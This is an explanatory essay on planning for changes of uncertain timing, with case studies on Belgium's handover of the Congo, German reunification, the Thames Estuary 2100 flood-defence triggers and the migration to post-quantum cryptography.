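### Why ministers thought an early date was safe

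Historians have usually argued that Belgium gave up its timetable because it was weak. The constitution barred the government from using its metropolitan troops for colonial purposes, and the public would not have accepted a war like the one France was fighting in Algeria. Tamamura accepts that these limits were real but points out that a reluctant government would normally drag out negotiations, which Belgium made little attempt to do. He argues that ministers gave way on the date because they hoped to keep control of the substance.

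De Schryver told an American diplomat that independence in 1960, rather than 1961, would win Congolese friendship and save Belgium from being driven out, as the Dutch had been from Indonesia. The cabinet at first meant to reserve defence, foreign affairs and money for Belgium, but the Congolese delegates refused, and De Schryver conceded all the powers on 10 February. Ministers then looked for less visible ways to keep Belgian influence. They planned to supply Belgian officials under a treaty of technical assistance, and they put the right to keep military bases into a treaty of friendship because officials advised that this would be more discreet than a military alliance. Eyskens wanted a Congolese government in office by mid-June so that it could ratify the treaty of friendship before independence. The two sides signed the treaty in time, but the Congo never ratified it.

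These documents help explain why the lack of Congolese officers did not alarm ministers more. The ministers expected Belgians to go on commanding the army and running the ministries, and on that assumption five months was enough. According to *Les soldats de Bula Matari*, De Schryver declared on 17 February 1960 that the army's duty to keep order had not changed, and that the Belgian government would not accept a force without discipline and hierarchy. Six days later he sped up officer training, but the first results were still three years away. The schedule depended on Congolese soldiers accepting white officers after independence, and they refused in the first week.

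Critics of the longer timetables had also suspected Belgium of trying to keep control, and they had good evidence. Belgium had for decades kept the Congolese out of higher education and responsible posts, and in 1959 ministers cited their immaturity as a reason to go slowly. A government that controls the preparations can keep using the lack of preparation to justify delay. Tödt concludes that this lack resulted directly from Belgian policy and was a sign of that policy's success.

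That suspicion fits van Bilsen less well. Legum reports that by 1960 he was the closest political adviser to Kasavubu, whose party had demanded immediate independence. The length of a timetable is poor evidence of its author's motives, since Belgian ministers tried to keep control first with a long transition and then with a very short one. Whether the slow work has begun is better evidence, and in the Congo most of it had started late or not at all.

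In October 1960, Legum judged in *The Congo (III)* that almost everything that could have gone wrong had. He thought the only exception was that ABAKO had not used Katanga's secession to force through a federal constitution of its own.

### Kohl's ten points

East Germany opened the Berlin Wall on 9 November 1989. On 28 November the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, presented a ten-point programme to parliament. He offered immediate practical help, and much larger economic aid once East Germany had irreversibly committed itself to political and economic reform. The two states would form a "treaty community" with joint commissions. After free elections in the East they would develop "confederative structures", and eventually a federation.

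Kohl gave no dates, though in private he expected unity to take five to ten years. He made the later stages depend on reforms in the East, in effect using triggers instead of a calendar. These triggers could not fully protect the programme against a wrong forecast, because they governed only what the two governments would do, and East Germans did not have to wait for either government.

West German law treated East Germans as citizens, so anyone who crossed the open border could live and work in the West. About 344,000 people moved in 1989. In early 1990 some 2,000 were leaving every day, and at that rate East Germany would have lost more than 4% of its population in a year. Demonstrators chanted that they would stay if the Deutsche Mark came and go to it if it did not. In early February, Kohl offered to negotiate a monetary union.

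As its authority weakened, the East German government brought the first free election forward from 6 May to 18 March. An alliance backed by Kohl campaigned for rapid unification and won 48% of the vote, against 22% for the Social Democrats, whom many had expected to win. After that, there was little support in the East for gradually forming a confederation in which both states continued to exist.

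The victors of 1945 could still have delayed unification, because they retained rights over Germany as a whole. On 10 February the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told Kohl that the Germans should decide for themselves whether to unite. Within days the two German states, the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France agreed to negotiate the international terms together. Gorbachev accepted in July that a united Germany could belong to NATO, and the six governments signed a treaty on 12 September. Kohl had good reason to hurry, since nobody knew how long Gorbachev would stay in power, and Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow him the following August.

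### A route already in law

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, provided two ways to unite the country. Under Article 146, the German people could adopt a new constitution to replace the Basic Law. Under Article 23, other parts of Germany could join West Germany, and the Basic Law would then take effect there.

Article 146 would have meant drafting and debating a constitution while people were leaving East Germany and the diplomatic opportunity might pass. Article 23 needed only a declaration by the East, and West Germany had used it before, when the Saarland joined in 1957. On 23 August 1990 the East German parliament voted 294 to 62 to join on 3 October. Critics complained, correctly, that East Germans were entering a finished state and had no chance to help design it, but this was also why the route was quick.

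Article 23 was a robust measure. It needed almost no upkeep and did not depend on a forecast, so it was as useful after 41 years as it would have been after five. It settled how the East could join but did nothing to prepare the eastern economy.

Some West Germans had worked on that problem. In 1952 the government founded a research council on reunification, the *Forschungsbeirat für Fragen der Wiedervereinigung Deutschlands*, whose experts studied the East German economy and drew up measures for returning it to a market system. The government dissolved the council in 1975, when policy had shifted towards coexisting with East Germany as a separate state. The council's work appears to have had little influence in 1990. Much of it was out of date, because the council had begun by planning for an economy that had left the market only a few years earlier, and by 1990 East Germany had had four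 decades of central planning. Losing the standing group of experts probably mattered more, because they could have revised the plans as conditions changed.

### The currency came first

Many West German economists wanted monetary union to come at the end of economic reform, or at least to advance alongside it. On 9 February 1990 the Council of Economic Experts, the government's independent advisers, warned Kohl in a letter against a quick union. They feared that a common currency would expose eastern firms to western competition before they were ready to compete, and would raise hopes of western incomes that only large transfers could satisfy. Karl Otto Pöhl, the president of West Germany's central bank, had dismissed the idea as fantastic days earlier.

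The union took effect on 1 July. Wages, pensions and a limited amount of savings converted at one East German mark to one Deutsche Mark, and most other assets and debts at two to one. In 1989 East German exporters spent about 4.4 East German marks to earn one Deutsche Mark in the West. Paying the same wage bill in Deutsche Marks therefore made their labour several times more expensive in western markets. Wages then rose further, as unions and employers agreed to bring them towards western levels within a few years.

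East German industrial output roughly halved during 1990. Total employment fell by about a third, from nearly ten million in 1989 to between six and seven million by 1993. Akerlof, Rose, Yellen and colleagues (1991), in *East Germany in from the Cold*, estimated that after currency union only about 8% of workers in the state industrial combines worked for firms that could cover even their running costs. They recommended subsidising wages to preserve jobs until productivity improved.

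The collapse does not prove that a gradual path was available. Poland and Czechoslovakia kept their own currencies and also lost a great deal of output, though less than East Germany. The East also lost markets in the Soviet bloc, and eastern shoppers turned to western goods. A weaker eastern currency would have protected some firms, but it would have left a wide wage gap across an open border, and migration had forced the government to act in the first place. The economists were largely right in their warnings about output and jobs, but they had much less to offer on how to keep people in the East during the years a gradual transition would take.

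The faster schedule still left Kohl a choice between better and worse policies. The Bundesbank had recommended converting wages at two to one, and large-scale wage subsidies would not have required delaying unification.

### Different positions when the calendar failed

Events overtook the timetable in both countries, but West Germany already had a complete set of working institutions that it could extend eastwards, including courts, pensions, unemployment insurance and political parties. It sent thousands of officials to help run eastern administrations, and public transfers to the East soon exceeded DM 100 billion a year. Eastern workers lost their jobs on a scale that would have threatened many new states, but they kept an income and a functioning government.

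Belgium had built an administration in the Congo that only Belgians could run, and these experienced officials left just as the new government needed them. The Congolese had a provisional constitution, passed by the Belgian parliament, but Belgium had not trained the officers the new state needed. West Germany had been just as wrong about the date, but its institutions made the error far less dangerous.

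### How a timetable can change its own date

A published timetable can bring forward the change it describes. Van Bilsen's plan helped to spread the demand for emancipation by giving educated Congolese a text to copy and then criticise. Mantels thinks that *Conscience africaine*'s moderate manifesto caused a stir because it was published at all, rather than because of its content. Later Belgian announcements had a similar effect. Once the government had conceded independence in principle, the parties could compete over the date and boycott the elections in the official schedule.

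The plan's influence is easy to exaggerate. Ghana's independence, de Gaulle's offer and the Léopoldville riots would probably have shortened any Belgian timetable. The Belgian government's silence may have done as much damage as the plan's publication, since ABAKO hardened its demands while the government was ignoring a request that still allowed thirty years. The same caution applies to Kohl's programme in Germany, which made unity an official aim but was announced after the migration had begun.

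The earlier example, with a five-year preparation and a 5% yearly chance of the change occurring, assumed that the planner's actions would not affect the date. Suppose publishing the timetable raises the yearly chance to 10%. A planner who starts at once then has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of finishing too late, compared with 22.6% before. Publication can also speed up the work, because schools can recruit openly and officials can train their successors. To keep the risk of finishing too late from rising above 22.6%, publication would have to cut the lead time from five years to just under two and a half.

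Belgium announced in January 1959 that the Congo would become independent, which encouraged demands for an earlier date. Belgium did not speed up the training of officers until February 1960, when independence was four months away.

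## Flood defence on the Thames: acting on measurements instead of dates

The planners who protect London have an easier task than Belgium's ministers had in one respect, because publishing a timetable for flood defences does not make the sea rise faster. But they do not know when they will need higher defences, because nobody can say how fast the sea will rise over the rest of the century. In 2012 the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. The plan ties each major upgrade to a water level and treats the date as an estimate that the agency will revise.

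The tidal defences include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and nine major barriers and gates. The best known is the Thames Barrier at Woolwich, in east London. The agency closes it when a North Sea storm threatens to push a much higher tide than usual up the river, so the walls upstream can be fairly low because they only have to hold back ordinary high tides. The barrier does not protect places downstream, so their walls are higher.

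### From water levels to decision dates

The planners first worked out how much water each defence could withstand. The London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the resulting thresholds. Two of them concern a storm tide so high that it has only a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year, with heights measured from Ordnance Datum, the zero level on British maps.

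| Defences | Threshold | Work to finish before the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Walls downstream of the barrier | The 0.1% storm tide at Southend exceeds 5.24 m | Raise them by 0.3 or 0.6 m |
| Walls upstream of the barrier | The barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Raise them by 0.5 m |
| Thames Barrier | The 0.1% storm tide at the barrier exceeds 6.5 m | Upgrade or replace it, and raise the downstream walls by another 1 to 1.5 m |

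The limit of 50 closures protects the barrier's reliability. Each closure takes time away from maintenance and blocks shipping. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the barrier open on more high tides.

Next, the planners listed what could follow each threshold. They considered many options for the barrier and rejected those that were ineffective, too expensive, or too harmful to the environment or to shipping (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021). Four pathways remained: improving the existing barrier, improving it later with the help of marshes that store flood water, building a new barrier downstream, or building one with locks. All four begin with maintaining and raising the existing walls. This robust measure lets the agency put off choosing a barrier without leaving London exposed.

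The planners then subtracted the lead time to find the deadline for their decision. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the chosen option has to be working by 2070, when the agency expects the present barrier to stop giving enough protection against storm tides. Because detailed design and construction take many years, the agency has to choose by 2040.

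Finally, they chose ten indicators to monitor. Sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences and the barrier's operation affect the schedule most directly. The others include population, habitat and public attitudes to flooding. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. The agency brings the deadlines forward if the sea is rising faster than expected, and can put them back if it is rising more slowly. The planned heights of the raised defences stay the same.

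### One threshold and two rates of rise

Suppose a sea wall in 2030 can cope with another 300 mm of sea-level rise and takes 30 years to replace. If the sea rises *r* millimetres a year, the wall becomes inadequate after 300/*r* years, and work on the replacement must begin 30 years before that.

| Rate of rise | Wall stops being adequate | Replacement must begin | Rise between 2030 and that date |
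|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm a year | 2090 | 2060 | 150 mm |
| 10 mm a year | 2060 | 2030 | 0 mm |

Doubling the rate halves the time until the wall is inadequate, but replacing it still takes 30 years, so the planner has to begin at once instead of in 30 years.

The last column shows why a planner cannot set one trigger height and rely on it. If the sea rises by 5 mm a year, work should begin when it has risen 150 mm. But if it rises by 10 mm a year, it will reach 150 mm in 2045, and a wall begun then will be ready in 2075, fifteen years too late. The correct trigger is 300 − 30*r* millimetres, where *r* is the rise in millimetres a year, so a faster rise requires a lower trigger.

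Even with accurate measurements, the planner has to forecast how fast the sea will rise during the lead time. Suppose it rises by 5 mm a year until 2060 and by 10 mm a year afterwards. The planner will measure 5 mm a year for three decades and, following the table, begin work on the new wall in 2060. The old wall will become inadequate in 2075, but the new one will not be ready until 2090.

The Thames plan depends on a forecast of this kind. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a monitoring review, reports that the sea at Southend rose by about 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with an average of 1.4 mm a year since 1911. For planning, the agency uses the highest of the official British projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. By 2018 the sea had risen only about 10 cm. To reach the projected level by 2100, it would have to rise by an average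 of nearly 13 mm a year, over three times the recent rate. The agency considers its measurements consistent with the projection so far, but they cannot yet show whether the later acceleration will happen.

### What moved in 2023

The agency published its first full update of the plan in 2023. The table compares the new deadlines with the old ones.

| Action | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
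| First raising of the downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choice of an option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| First raising of the upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| Upgraded or new barrier in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second raising of the upstream walls | 2100 | 2090 |

The sea had been rising at about the rate the original plan projected, so sea-level measurements alone do not explain these changes. The deadline for the upstream walls moved partly because the agency adopted a higher projection and a better model of how often the barrier would close. Brand and Haigh describe the model in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. It simulates many possible futures and counts the closures in each, accounting for storm surges, forecasting errors, river flows and the tidal cycles that make high tides higher in some years than in others. The peaks of those cycles helped bring the deadline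 forward by fifteen years.

The Environment Agency brought forward the choice of a new barrier because it now allows 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20. The barrier still has to be working by 2070. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* also increases the time for planning the downstream upgrades from 5 years to between 10 and 15. The deadline for those upgrades is still 2040, so if planning takes 15 years, it had to begin by 2025, even before allowing any time for construction.

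Monitoring the sea could not have revealed these errors. An organisation that uses triggers needs to check its lead times as regularly as its indicators. It also has good reason to try some of the work early, because the first few upgrades will show how long the rest are likely to take.

### The general method and the Dutch delta

The Thames plan uses one of several related methods that researchers developed in Britain and the Netherlands at about the same time. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined two of these methods into a general procedure in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. They use the term *adaptation tipping point* for the conditions under which an action no longer meets its objectives. The action's *sell-by date* is when those conditions arrive, which varies between scenarios.

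A planner needs to know the sell-by date only roughly. Haasnoot and colleagues give the example of a tipping point that arrives in 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. If the next action takes 30 years to prepare, the planner can safely wait ten years before starting preparations, provided the range is right.

The planner then draws a map like a metro map, on which each line is an action. A line ends at its tipping point, and interchanges show where the planner can switch to another action. In Haasnoot and colleagues' example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. One possible replacement fails about five years later. Two others work for the whole century, and a fourth does so in every scenario except one. A scorecard beside the map compares costs and side effects. The map helps planners notice when an attractive first step would soon need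 replacing or would close off later options.

Haasnoot and colleagues took triggers and *signposts*, the things to monitor, from the other method. A trigger can lead planners to correct the plan, or to reassess it completely if events have invalidated its assumptions.

The Dutch researchers worked this way because new climate scenarios had forced the Netherlands to update its plans and regulations, and they wanted a method that depended less on any particular set of scenarios. In *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the method, recount this history and review 238 papers on the approach. They found that it was moving from theory into practice, but that governments still had to solve the problems of long-term planning and funding.

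There is little evidence that plans made this way turn out better than others. The 2013 paper tested the procedure on a model of the Rhine delta and acknowledged that following a single real plan over time cannot prove that a method works unless a competing plan is run alongside it for comparison.

The Dutch government applies adaptive planning through its Delta Programme, which covers flood protection, fresh water and adapting towns and land to a changing climate. A Delta Commissioner leads the programme, and a dedicated Delta Fund pays for part of the work. According to the Delta Programme, the whole approach is reviewed every six years. The Netherlands also ran a separate research programme on sea-level rise. The minister reported its completion to parliament in June 2026 in the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026).

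The commissioner, Co Verdaas, presented the second six-yearly review on 7 September 2026 and concluded that continuing on the current course was not an option, according to *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, by the regional water authority HHNK. All eight of the programme's areas had already expected to adjust their strategies. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that he wanted the country to double its spending on water. That summer the Rhine had fallen to its lowest level in 80 years and the government had formally declared a water shortage. Dutch planners therefore have to watch for drought as well as flooding, and good measures against one may do little against the other.

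The review served its purpose as a scheduled reassessment because it showed ministers that the existing strategy was no longer enough. That does not guarantee they will pay for a new one. The commissioner had already said that the Delta Fund was too small for the necessary dike upgrades, mainly because the country needed more of them than expected.

### How fast the sea could rise

Planning around triggers requires long warning, which sea level usually provides because it changes slowly and tide gauges can measure it to within millimetres. Planners watching for a political crisis, or for a dangerous ability in an AI model, have no measure as steady as this.

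The Thames planners tested their options against a deliberately extreme scenario, known as High++ or H++. In their first version, extreme water levels rose by 4.2 metres by 2100. After further research they reduced this to 2.7 metres, according to an announcement on PreventionWeb, a United Nations website about disaster risk. The central estimate was 0.9 metres. Lowering the worst case did not change the first few decades of work, because every pathway began with the same walls.

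The worst case may now need to be more severe. Weeks, Allison and colleagues argue in *A New Framework to Explore High-End Sea Level Rise for the UK* that the H++ scenario, which dates from 2009, does not reflect current knowledge of how ice sheets can become unstable. Their replacement includes maximum rates of more than 100 mm a year. Ten years at that rate would add a metre, nearly as much as the agency's planning projection for 1990 to 2100.

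In an earlier study, Lonsdale et al. asked people involved in managing the Thames how they would respond if the West Antarctic ice sheet began to collapse in 2030 and the sea rose five metres over the following century. That is an average of 50 mm a year, or 1.5 metres during the 30 years that the agency allows for a new barrier. The researchers considered the scenario highly unlikely but not physically implausible.

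If the sea rose this fast, the agency could choose an option promptly and still finish too late, or finish a barrier that soon proved too low. Monitoring the ice sheets might give some extra warning. Otherwise the main protection is to shorten the lead time by completing designs, getting approvals and securing the land before anyone knows whether London will need them.

### Land, money and legal powers

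Until the Environment Agency chooses an option, it needs rights to the land for all of them, including four areas of marsh for flood storage. A new barrier would need sites on the riverbanks, which the agency wants to secure by 2050. It has marked out two areas of interest, about 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, and will narrow them down later. Demand for land along the estuary is very high. Each year of delay keeps the options open, but it also keeps land from other uses or risks letting someone build on it.

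The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the plan will cost about £16.2 billion from 2023 to 2100. The estimate has risen by around 50% since 2012, partly because of inflation and partly because the defences are deteriorating faster than expected. The plan sets deadlines for the work, but PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* notes that it is unclear how anyone will pay for it. A trigger does little good if the money for the response still depends on a future budget negotiation, as it did in Britain's rearmament after 1932.

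The agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length, so it also depends on the other organisations and landowners responsible for the rest. In London, an Act of 1879 lets it carry out maintenance that an owner has neglected and recover the cost. Elsewhere on the estuary, it has no express power to compel owners to maintain their defences.

One indicator has already fallen short of its target, which is to have at least 98% of the fixed defences in the required condition. The figure was 98.6% in the 2015 review but had fallen to 97.5% by 2021. The agency promised to prioritise repairing its own substandard defences and to work with the owners of the others. This was a reasonable response to a small shortfall, but it showed how much the agency relies on cooperation when an indicator gets worse.

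### Disputes over the barrier

None of the plan's three main thresholds has yet triggered a major decision. The plan came closest to a test in 2013–14, when the agency closed the barrier 50 times in one year. This did not reach the limit, which is an average of 50 closures a year. The press article *Before the flood* (e-mc2.gr) reports 74 closures in the 2010s, which leaves only 24 for the rest of the decade. In 2021 the agency found no statistically significant increase in closures since the barrier opened.

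The agency was right not to treat one exceptional year as a trend. But the barrier still needs maintenance in such a year, and an average can hide how little time was available for it. A critic quoted by PreventionWeb warned that the same combination of tidal surges and heavy rain could easily recur, and argued that planning was too slow.

The agency also has some control over the number of closures. It closes the barrier to keep out the sea, to reduce river flooding in west London, and sometimes as a precaution when the tide forecast is uncertain. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* calls for better forecasts by 2030 and for work with the affected west London communities until 2035. By then the agency plans to have stopped closing the barrier for smaller river floods. This will delay when closures reach the limit but increase the flood risk in those communities.

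Ivan Haigh, who developed the closure model with the agency, has said that the barrier will reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if the agency keeps closing it for river floods. He is fairly confident that it can last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency stops doing so, improves its forecasts and raises London's walls. Even 2060 is ten years before the agency expects to have a replacement. Because a replacement takes 30 years to deliver, having one by 2060 would require a decision by 2030, and having one by 2050 would have required a decision by 2020. Haigh gave his dates to a journalist, not in a published estimate, so they carry less weight than the plan's own analysis. The gap is still large enough to be worth addressing when the agency reassesses all the options, which it has promised to do by 2030. The agency has also said that a new roadmap for choosing an option could lead to a decision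 before 2040.

The hydrologist Hannah Cloke disputes the lead time. According to e-mc2.gr, she noted that Britain took 31 years to build the present barrier after the North Sea flood of 1953. Much of that time passed before construction began, since Parliament did not authorise the barrier until 1972. Thirty years should therefore be enough once the agency and ministers have chosen an option, but last time it took nineteen years to get that far after a flood that killed more than 300 people in England.

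## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Governments and companies expect that someone will build a quantum computer able to break the encryption in common use. They have to replace that encryption, and they know this will take years. But nobody can say when the computer will exist, and they have no measurement to watch that would show how close it is.

Quantum computers could break public-key cryptography, which computers use to agree on a secret key over an open network and to check digital signatures. A digital signature shows who issued a message or a piece of software and that nobody has altered it. The two main kinds of public-key cryptography are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem. Ordinary computers cannot solve either problem at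 the sizes in use. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both efficiently.

Anyone with a large enough quantum computer could read intercepted web traffic, log in as someone else, or sign a malicious software update in the manufacturer's name. Some encryption would remain secure. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose cryptographic standards are used worldwide, believes its stronger symmetric ciphers, in which both sides already share a key, will still meet its requirements.

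The date when quantum computers can break encryption depends partly on engineering. Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors, so designers usually combine hundreds of *physical* qubits into one reliable *logical* qubit. Nobody knows how quickly engineers can build machines with enough logical qubits. The date also depends on how many qubits an attack needs. Researchers keep finding ways to reduce that number, so the expected date can get earlier even in a year when hardware doesn't improve.

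### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that organisations have to replace vulnerable systems before a large quantum computer exists, and even earlier if they need long-term confidentiality. His rule for deciding whether they are in time uses three periods, all counted in years from today:

- *x* is how long the data must stay secret
- *y* is how long it will take to migrate to new encryption
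- *z* is how long it will be until the machine exists.

An organisation that starts migrating today will go on using some of its old encryption until year *y*. Whatever it sends on the last day has to stay secret for another *x* years, until year *x* + *y*. Anyone who recorded the message can read it from year *z*. Some data is therefore exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, replacing its encryption takes 7 years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in year 12. A record sent in year 7 must stay secret until year 17 but becomes readable in year 12, so it is exposed for five years. Records sent in the first two years are safe because their 10 years are over by the time the computer arrives. To protect every record, the hospital would have to finish replacing its encryption within two years.

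Planners usually decide whether they can safely wait by comparing warning time with lead time. Here the need for secrecy adds *x* to the lead time, so the hospital can finish its migration five years before the machine arrives and still be too late to protect some of its records.

The rule is harder to use when *z* is a range of dates. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration. No exposure can exceed ten years, because the records do not have to stay secret longer than that.

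| Machine arrives in year | Chance | Longest exposure, 7-year migration | Longest exposure, 4-year migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10 years | 9 years |
| 12 | 30% | 5 years | 2 years |
| 16 | 20% | 1 year | none |
| 25 | 40% | none | none |

The hospital has a 60% chance of exposing some records, even though the average arrival date is 17.3 years away. A planner who put only that average into the inequality would wrongly conclude that the hospital was safe, since 10 + 7 is less than 17.3. Finishing in four years lowers the chance to 40% and cuts the average of the longest exposures from 2.7 years to 1.5.

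In April 2015, Mosca put the chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key cryptography at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. The security company Utimaco quotes these odds in *What is the Mosca-theorem?* If an organisation began a seven-year migration in 2015 to protect data that had to stay secret for ten years, all of that data would be safe only if no such computer arrived before 2032. On Mosca's odds, the organisation had at best an even chance of protecting it all.

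As of late 2026, nobody is known to have built a quantum computer that can break the encryption. Given Mosca's original odds, that only lowers the chance of one existing by 2031 from 50% to about 42% (5/12).

### Why encryption usually comes before signatures

An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. Security officials call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Upgrading the encryption afterwards does not protect a recording the attacker already holds, so long-lived secrets are at risk years before such a computer exists.

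Most signatures only have to be trustworthy when a computer checks them. Someone who obtains a quantum computer in 2035 cannot use it to log in to a bank in 2030. For these signatures *x* is close to zero, so the migration is in time if it finishes before a quantum computer arrives. In the invented example, a seven-year migration of signatures has a 10% chance of being late.

Planners therefore usually replace key-agreement methods first, starting with systems that hold long-lived secrets, and signatures afterwards. Equipment that will stay in service for a long time is an exception. If a device sold today can check only elliptic-curve signatures and cannot be updated, its owner will still be relying on them when a quantum computer can break them. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) includes "trust now,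 exploit later" among its warnings.

Cryptocurrencies have a harder problem, because owners authorise payments with signatures and usually have no bank to reverse a theft. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are vulnerable and dormant. Many of the owners may have lost their keys, in which case they could not move the coins to a safer system however much warning they had.

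### The first official dates

In May 2022 a US national security memorandum set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk to federal systems as feasible by 2035. NIST had not yet published replacements for the vulnerable algorithms. According to Infobae's *Qué es la criptografía poscuántica* (2026), NIST began with 82 proposals from 25 countries and took eight years to publish the first three standards, in August 2024. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures.

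That November, NIST (2024) published a draft timetable for retiring the old algorithms in two steps. Organisations may still use a *deprecated* algorithm but must accept the risk, while NIST's standards no longer permit them to protect data with a *disallowed* one. The draft's table for signatures, which the energy standards body NAESB reproduced, deprecated only the weaker keys, including 2048-bit RSA, after 2030 and disallowed all the vulnerable signature algorithms after 2035.

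NIST says that earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use. At that pace, the standards published in August 2024 would reach full use between 2034 and 2044. To finish by 2035, organisations would have to complete this transition about as fast as the fastest earlier one.

The work takes so long because cryptography is built into almost everything. An organisation has to find where it uses the old algorithms, then wait for suppliers to update software libraries, security hardware and certificates. The updated products also have to work with one another. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* contrasts this with ordinary security failures, where a company can patch a bug or remove malware soon after finding it.

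### How the estimates fell

While governments were setting these dates, the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break RSA encryption shrank. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) calculated that 20 million physical qubits could break a 2048-bit RSA key in eight hours. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, Gidney (2025) lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. Both papers assume a flat grid of qubits, one error per thousand operations and an error-checking cycle of one microsecond, so the whole reduction in qubits came from better methods.

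Much of the saving comes from storing idle qubits more compactly. Gidney's design has three parts:

- 1,280 idle logical qubits, at 430 physical qubits each, need 550,400
- 131 active ones, at 1,352 each, need 177,112
- the area that carries out the operations needs 170,352.

The total is 897,864, which he rounds up to a million for safety. His method saves space but takes more time. Each run takes about twelve hours, and an attack needs about nine runs. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) credits a factor of four in the twentyfold reduction to better algorithms and the rest to a better physical layout.

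Two papers in March 2026 covered elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses much shorter keys than RSA and therefore takes a smaller quantum computer to break. Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, found that a quantum computer with 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits could break the 256-bit curve that protects Bitcoin. On hardware like Gidney's, the attack would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and about twenty minutes. An attacker could do half the calculation in advance and finish within about nine minutes of seeing a public key, slightly less than the average time Bitcoin takes to record a block of payments.

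*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers a machine made of individual atoms held by laser light. The atoms can move during a calculation, which allows much denser error correction than a fixed grid. Cain and colleagues work at the California Institute of Technology and Oratomic, a California company.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time for one key |
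|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | about 20 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | about 10 days |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days |

The 10,000-qubit figure in the title of Cain and colleagues' paper applies to their slowest designs, which take nearly three years to break a single key, roughly a hundred times as long as the 26,000-qubit version. A government might wait that long for one very valuable secret, but it could not read traffic in bulk that way.

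The two March results are also not fully independent, because Cain and colleagues' fastest times use the circuits from Google's paper. Google withheld those circuits to avoid helping attackers, and instead published a cryptographic proof that it has circuits of the stated size that give correct answers on 9,000 random tests. The proof supports the count of logical qubits, but the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits also depends on assumptions about hardware.

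Others soon matched the withheld work. By June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits* had reported designs with 1,192 and 1,446 logical qubits. In November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited another estimate of 25 to 28 million basic operations, compared with 70 million or more in Google's paper.

Suppose the largest quantum computer doubles in size every two years. A twentyfold fall in the number of qubits required then reduces *z* by more than eight and a half years. A planner who tracked only the hardware would miss this, just as the Environment Agency could not learn from monitoring the sea that its barrier would take longer to build.

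### Shorter deadlines in 2026

On 25 March 2026 Google announced that it would finish its own migration by 2029. Its post, *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, cites progress in hardware, error correction and estimates of the computing resources needed for factoring. According to Deeplinks' *Yikes, Encryption's Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026), the two new papers prompted the decision. Cain and colleagues' paper is dated 31 March, so that can be only partly right unless Google had seen the paper in advance.

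Google also moved authentication, including the signatures that prove identity online, to the front of its work and advised others to do the same. The internet company Cloudflare, in its own roadmap, took this as a sign that Google was worried a quantum computer able to break current encryption could arrive as early as 2030. This inference is reasonable, because forged signatures become the urgent problem only if the machine might arrive before the signature migration is finished. But Google may also have put authentication first because more of that work remained, since it had already begun adding the new cryptography to its Chrome browser.

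At the time, Google's date was two years ahead of the NSA's and six years ahead of the target for most US agencies, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Aggressively Targets 2029 to Migrate Fully to PQC* (2026). The US government shortened its schedule in June, when the White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gave agencies until the end of 2030 to replace key agreement in their most important systems and until the end of 2031 to replace signatures. The order also directed regulators to propose a rule requiring many contractors to meet NIST's new standards by the end of 2030.

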